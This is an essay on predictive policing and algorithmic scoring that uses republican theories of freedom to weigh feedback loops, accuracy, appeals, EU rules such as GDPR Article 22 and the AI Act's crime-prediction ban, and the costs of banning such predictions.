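In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published place-forecasting algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Oakland's police were not following the algorithm.

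The same loop can form around one person. Los Angeles gave a point for each quality police contact, and the bulletins were meant to list people for officers to seek out. Suppose two men are both gang members on parole, one with five such contacts and the other with four. They have 15 and 14 points, and only the first makes the list. Officers look out for him and record eight more contacts in the next year, against two for the second man. The scores are now 23 and 16, even if they behaved identically. Department staff said a contact counted only if it involved a gun, which would slow the loop, but nobody had written that rule down.

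It is uncertain how strongly such loops work in practice. In Chicago, the later scores counted arrests, and listing people led to more recorded contacts but no detectable rise in arrests overall. In Amsterdam, PILP points out, a young person's time on the list depended on what police recorded about them, so the extra attention that came with being listed could keep them on the list longer.

### Forecasting places instead of people

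Most predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues tested a model adapted from earthquake aftershock research. It predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst did. Patrols that followed the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analyst's had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing, though Saunders and colleagues note that the trial may have been too small to detect one and that some districts did not fully carry out the programme.

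After eight years of using the commercial product, PredPol, the Los Angeles police could not measure its effect on crime (MuckRock, *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*). In 2023 The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the same company, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime that police later recorded.

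A forecast of where crime will happen doesn't name anyone, so deputies can't use it to choose one family to visit for years. It can still expose everyone who lives on a flagged block to more stops, and those residents have even less to appeal against than a person on a list.

### Using similar predictions to offer help

Saunders and colleagues observed that false positives matter much less when the intervention is benign and cheap. Sara Heller and colleagues pursued this idea in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), which used police records on almost 644,000 people in Chicago to forecast who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot, about 130 times the rate for the average resident. The researchers chose this outcome partly because arrests reflect police behaviour, whereas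 gunshot wounds usually come to light regardless of what police do. They argued for using the forecasts to offer social services and saw legal and ethical barriers to using them for law enforcement.

The READI Chicago experiment tested such an offer, an 18-month subsidised job combined with cognitive behavioural therapy for men at very high risk of gun violence. An algorithm picked some of the men, outreach workers referred others, and others came from jails and prisons. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,456 men either to receive the offer or to a comparison group. The comparison group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, so the selection had found men at very high risk.

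The benefits were less clear, as the main outcome, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this could still be chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. The men referred by outreach workers had 79% fewer such arrests and 43% fewer victimisations. Among them, the gains were largest for those whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. The outreach workers may have known something that police records don't contain, such as who was ready to change.

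Only 55% of the men who received the offer started the programme. The other 45% matter just as much for a theory of freedom, because they could decline and go on as before. On Pettit's account, an offer like that adds an option without removing any. Chicago's police had also visited people to connect them with social services, but under the department's own rules, anyone who received such a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had turned down the services. Amsterdam's Top400 also helped with debts, school places and medical costs, but the body that arranged the help worked alongside police and prosecutors.

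### Whether a better list would have freed anyone

Police can dominate people even when they use an inaccurate list. In Pasco, where the forecasts were crude, one plaintiff said the sheriff's office "treated me like it could do anything it wanted", which is close to a definition of domination. A parent who expects a citation whenever a deputy sees the lawn has good reason for fear and deference, which is a sign of domination under Pettit's eyeball test.

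The list mattered because deputies used it to choose which families to visit, much as the employer used its forecast to choose whose shifts to change. Only one of the four plaintiffs was on the list, and the other three were parents of listed children, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). The list's errors therefore mattered less, since more accurate forecasts of what the children would do could not have removed the parents' complaint.

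Many people listed in Los Angeles may never have noticed a difference. Carter would say that they lost little freedom if officers were unlikely to act. A republican would reply that they still depended on what the local commander decided to do with the bulletin. The approved wording warned officers that a listing did not justify a stop. This would have been a real limit if the department had enforced it. But one area's bulletins told officers to stop the listed person, and later ones told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

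Suppose a list named exactly those people who would shoot somebody in the coming year if nobody stepped in. No innocent person would be on it, which would be a large gain, but three problems would remain. The list wouldn't determine what officers may do to the people on it, and Pasco's methods would be no more lawful if every forecast were true. It would also do nothing for those people's relatives. And once police had acted, nobody could check whether the forecast had been right, a problem that Matsumi and Solove call preemptive intervention. Perfect accuracy would make this last problem worse, because officials would have less reason to listen to a man who insisted that he would never have shot anyone.

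Greater accuracy reduces the number of people a programme disturbs. With Heller and colleagues' precision of 13%, a programme reaches 65 future victims by contacting 500 people. At a tenth of that precision, it would have to contact 5,000. The extra 4,500 contacts would waste money if they were job offers, but if they were visits from deputies, 4,500 more households would have to put up with them. Greater accuracy would leave those households freer on Carter's measure, but on Pettit's they would still depend on the police unless something stopped officers from visiting whomever they liked.

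The Pasco sheriff's office told a court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. After the settlement, it declared that it "will never apologize for keeping our community safe", according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The settlement bars the office from reviving the programme, and a federal court kept the power to enforce that ban, so the families no longer have to rely on the office's own decision to stop.

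## Which controls could make predictive power non-dominating

Republican theorists agree that a check on power has to come from outside, like the court order in Pasco County, but they disagree about what kind of check ends domination.

### Rules or control

Frank Lovett argued in earlier work that power dominates when no effective, publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. He imagines a group that rules over others as it pleases. The weaker groups can't overthrow it, so they ask only for its privileges to be written down and for independent judges to enforce them. The rulers agree, because the rules will favour them anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups are then less dominated, even though the rules are unfair.

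Pettit asks for more than Lovett does. He thinks power stops dominating people only when they control it, and the weaker groups in Lovett's story control nothing. The hardest cases for Lovett are Jim Crow segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa, both of which worked partly through written law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lovett was willing to say such regimes might stop dominating people if officials kept strictly to explicit rules. They would still be oppressive, but he could attribute that to a different evil. This is hard to accept, because white citizens had a say in the rules and black citizens did not.

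Christopher McCammon's account helps show what each side gets right. Suppose a society lets one man harass another only by putting him in the stocks, not by whipping him, and reliably enforces this limit. The victim has gained something, because the harasser no longer decides everything alone. But a group can also make rules without consulting anyone outside it. Rules therefore reduce domination by the people who apply them but may not reduce domination by the people who write them. This is compatible with Lovett's later work, which counts any public constraint on frustrating other people's choices as a possible reduction in domination.

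### A published score with no exceptions

A hypothetical housing office allocates subsidised flats using a formula that predicts who will fall behind on rent. An applicant gets three points for each missed payment in the past two years, four for an eviction, and one for each change of address in the past five years. The office refuses anyone with six or more points. It publishes the formula on its website, software applies it, and no official can make an exception.

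An applicant who has missed one payment and moved three times scores six, so the office refuses her. She has no reason to flatter the clerk, who can neither help nor harm her. Lovett would rightly count this as a gain over an office where the clerk decides.

On Pettit's view, the committee that wrote the formula still dominates applicants if they have no say in its decisions, because they then depend on its will. The software carries out that will more faithfully than clerks ever did. If the committee decides next January that each move counts for two points, someone with three moves and a perfect payment record goes from three points to six and loses the flat.

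The formula also can't take account of a woman who moved three times to escape a violent partner. Letting an official make exceptions would help her, but it would bring back the discretion that the rule removed, so someone would need the power to review the exceptions too.

Machine-learned forecasts make Lovett's condition even harder to meet, because applicants, like the bakers, could know the cut-off and still not know how to stay below it. The rule would also change each time the office retrained the model, without anyone choosing the new rule.

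Pettit's standard is hard to meet because hardly any citizen controls a modern state in a meaningful way. If he settles for a fair share of control, he brings in fairness, a moral idea that his definition was meant to do without. A more practical test is contestation, which means that the people affected can challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed by somebody who doesn't answer to the predictor.

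| Control | What the refused applicant gets | Can it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and exit | She may withhold her data or apply elsewhere | Only if she can find a comparable flat |
| Disclosure | She learns that there is a score and what went into it | No |
| Explanation | She learns that her three moves cost her the flat | No, but it tells her what to argue |
| Individual appeal | An independent body looks at her case again | Yes, for her, but the formula stays |
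| Limits on data and inference | The office may not count moves | Yes, for everyone, if a regulator enforces the limit |
| Democratic oversight | Applicants' representatives can amend or veto the formula | Yes, for everyone |
| Ban | The office may not score applicants | Yes, but it must choose tenants some other way |

### Why one person's refusal doesn't work

Consent fails because others can predict sensitive information about a person from data about many other people, a problem central to the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's work. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that such predictions violate a person's predictive privacy if they are made against the person's will or without their knowledge and lead to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The predictions don't have to be accurate. A model can establish that smokers get cancer more often, but an insurer that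 treats one smoker, Alice, as a future cancer patient is betting on a single case. Mühlhoff calls this step from a population to a person the "prediction gap".

Older privacy law was written to prevent dangers such as the theft of records and the re-identification of anonymous ones. In the 1990s, for example, Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants with the names removed, and the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's. But predicting a fact about someone requires only that other people disclose the same fact about themselves, along with harmless data. If one in 500 of Facebook's more than two billion users stated their sexual orientation, the company would have over four million examples and could use them to learn to guess everybody else's.

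As Benn and Lazar argued, one user's refusal to share data achieves little. Mühlhoff (2023) adds in *Predictive privacy* that people who click "agree" also decide for strangers, who may suffer from what the data reveal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does little to prevent this because it covers only personal data. A company can strip the names from its records and train a model on what is left. On the current interpretation, it can even meet a request to erase someone's data by anonymising the data. The trained model then counts as anonymous too, and the company can sell it.

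Mühlhoff's definition of a predictive privacy violation became more republican between the two articles. In 2021, a violation required that the prediction lead to a decision, so an unused prediction did not count, though Mühlhoff left open whether it should. In 2023, it was enough that unequal treatment could result. He also added a collective definition of predictive privacy as the protection of the community against the predictive capacities of large data processors, and argued that safeguards should apply before anyone uses those capacities. Pettit objects to unused power on similar grounds.

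Mühlhoff proposes several changes to the law:

- Regulators should treat inferred facts like recorded ones, whether or not they are correct.
- Companies should have to use anonymised data and trained models only for permitted purposes, and perhaps register the models with a supervisor.
- Consent should not be a sufficient legal basis when the data will feed a predictive model.
- Groups should be able to demand information about a model, and have it corrected or deleted if it discriminates.

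The last of these comes closest to contestation because it can change the model itself. An association of housing applicants could force the office to stop counting moves, which no single appeal would do.

The definition also covers forecasts that most people want. A bank that spots a stolen card, for example, predicts something about its customer without the customer's knowledge. Mühlhoff proposes that legislators list acceptable purposes after public debate, and suggests health research, spam filtering and content moderation. Whoever writes that list gains a good deal of power, so the proposal's success depends on how democratic the debate is. Mühlhoff also warns that communal ownership of data does not guarantee protection, because a cooperative could train a model that others then use against a minority.

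### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a seemingly strong right to refuse decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, a person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

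Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Mühlhoff objected in 2023 that an organisation could escape it by having a poorly paid worker click through the computer's decisions. Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sent it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

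Under the ruling, a software company in the EU could no longer say that it only gave advice if letting agencies simply followed its score. The renter whom forty agencies turned away could then hold the company responsible, but would still have to show how heavily the agencies relied on the score.

The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that people are entitled to understand the procedure and principles that produced their result, and that sending them a complex formula is not enough. Explanation alone has limits, as Maas's example of a dictator's well-informed subjects shows. It is much more useful when people also have a right to contest the decision, because an applicant who knows which fact counted against her can dispute it.

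Having a human review an algorithm's decisions may change very little. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could override the algorithm, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites the Dutch data protection authority's view that human intervention must contribute meaningfully to a decision and not be merely symbolic.

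Article 22 is itself under negotiation, as the European Commission has proposed loosening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

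The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament will probably agree its position in February 2027, so the old Article 22 still applies for now. The Council's text would also let companies process personal data without consent to develop and run AI if they have a "legitimate interest". Mühlhoff also wants to rely less on consent, but he would replace it with a list of permitted purposes rather than the company's own interest.

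### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The reasoning is that the authorities should judge people by what they have done. A ban of this kind removes the means of interfering, which is close to what Pettit asks for, and it doesn't depend on the suspect finding out about the score or hiring a lawyer.

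Its scope is narrow, however. The Future of Privacy Forum lists several things that fall outside it:

- systems that support a human assessment which already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity
- forecasts about places, if they don't profile individuals
- predictions of administrative offences
- risk assessments of companies and other legal entities
- systems used exclusively for national security.

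The European Commission's guidelines require any facts police add to a profile to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that they cannot evade the ban with a token addition. Amsterdam could still argue that its use of ProKid+ was allowed by pointing to each young person's earlier arrest, but lawyers could dispute whether an old arrest is "directly linked" to a robbery that nobody has committed. A European force that used AI to pick out children by their school grades and absences, as Pasco's office did without any such limit, would have a much weaker defence.

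In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It leaves the crime-prediction ban unchanged but postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems in sensitive fields, including policing, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

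A police tool that the ban doesn't cover normally falls into the high-risk category, which requires human oversight, among other things. The delay means those duties won't apply until December 2027, though data protection law still covers such tools.

Inspection can expose and help correct errors that individuals can't detect on their own. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would reoffend. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. If that error rate held across all uses, OxRec would have misjudged about 11,000 cases a year. No single offender could have discovered the problem, because a person who sees one wrong score can't tell whether the model is unreliable or made a rare mistake.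 But offenders still had no say in what replaced it.

### American measures

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, requires a lender or landlord who turns down an applicant because of a credit or tenant report to tell them so, and lets the applicant dispute errors in the report. People can contest the facts in a report, but not the weight a model gives to those facts. For example, a renter can get an eviction that never happened removed, but can't object under the Act that the model treats people who move often as bad tenants.

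California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to profile a consumer's preferences, behaviour or abilities. Mühlhoff considers the Act clearer on this point than the GDPR. Californians can therefore ask a company what it has inferred about them, but they need to know which company to ask.

New York City's bill against personalised pricing limits what a business may do with personal data. If enforced, it can protect a rider whose phone is at 4% battery even if the rider doesn't know that a forecast exists. That makes it better suited to secret predictions than any right a person has to claim.

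### Who appeals, and who wins

Evidence suggests that people who appeal often win, but few people appeal. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter and disputed it, and roughly four in five of those got a report changed. Just over one in ten of all participants saw their credit score change as a result. Participants had expert help, which most consumers lack.

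Private Medicare insurers, which cover older and disabled Americans, refused to approve a treatment in advance 3.2 million times in 2023, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals and won at least partly in 81.7% of the appeals, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. KFF's figures don't separate the refusals that relied on a prediction, but appealing is likely to be at least as hard when a score is secret.

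People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. But even if only 40% of those who didn't appeal would have won, challenging their refusals would have overturned more than a million of them.

A right of appeal restrains a predictor only if enough people have the time to appeal, and sick people often don't. An unused right can still protect people, just as an unused power can dominate them, if insurers expect appeals and refuse less often because of them. But on these figures, nine in ten refusals go unchallenged, and an insurer that knows this has little reason to be careful.

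Appeals also do nothing about harms too small for anyone to contest, such as a 40-cent surcharge. Mühlhoff points out that damage spread over thousands of people can be considerable for society even if each person has little to bring to court. Class actions and regulators who can act without a complaint are better remedies for these harms.

### What strict controls would cost

Forecasts often replace worse human judgments. Mühlhoff himself notes that bank advisers judged borrowers by stereotype long before machine learning, and that recruiters guessed how applicants would perform. A ban on scores returns decisions to these people, whose reasons may be harder to challenge than a formula, so on Lovett's view a ban could increase domination.

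The strongest evidence against banning such predictions comes from American courts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to compare judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with an algorithm's forecasts of who would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following the forecasts could cut the jail population by up to 42% with no rise in missed court dates, or cut missed court dates by about a quarter with no more people in jail. These are simulations, and real judges might not follow the forecasts. But if the true reductions are even half as large, a ban would keep thousands of people in jail unnecessarily.

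Banning a prediction can also hurt some people and help others. Suppose a bank lends €1,000 for a year to each of 1,000 people. Of these, 900 have a 2% chance of defaulting and 100 have a 20% chance, and the bank loses the whole loan when someone defaults. With an accurate score, it can break even by charging the first group about 2% interest and the second 25%. If the score is banned, it has to charge everybody about 4%. The ban costs each of the 900 about €19 and saves each of the 100 about €210. If half of the safer borrowers then left, the rate for the rest would rise to about 5.6%. Reasonable people will disagree about which arrangement is fairer, which is a good reason to let the public decide rather than the bank.

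Protective forecasts are the hardest to give up. Sara Heller and colleagues, for example, wanted to use their model of who would be shot in Chicago to guide offers of help. Article 5(1)(d) would not forbid such a model in Europe, because it covers only the risk of committing an offence. But Chicago's police had searched their own list of likely victims for suspects, and a rule about what a model predicts can't allow offers of help while forbidding searches for suspects. Mühlhoff's purpose limits could, because they would attach to the model and still apply if social workers passed it to the police.
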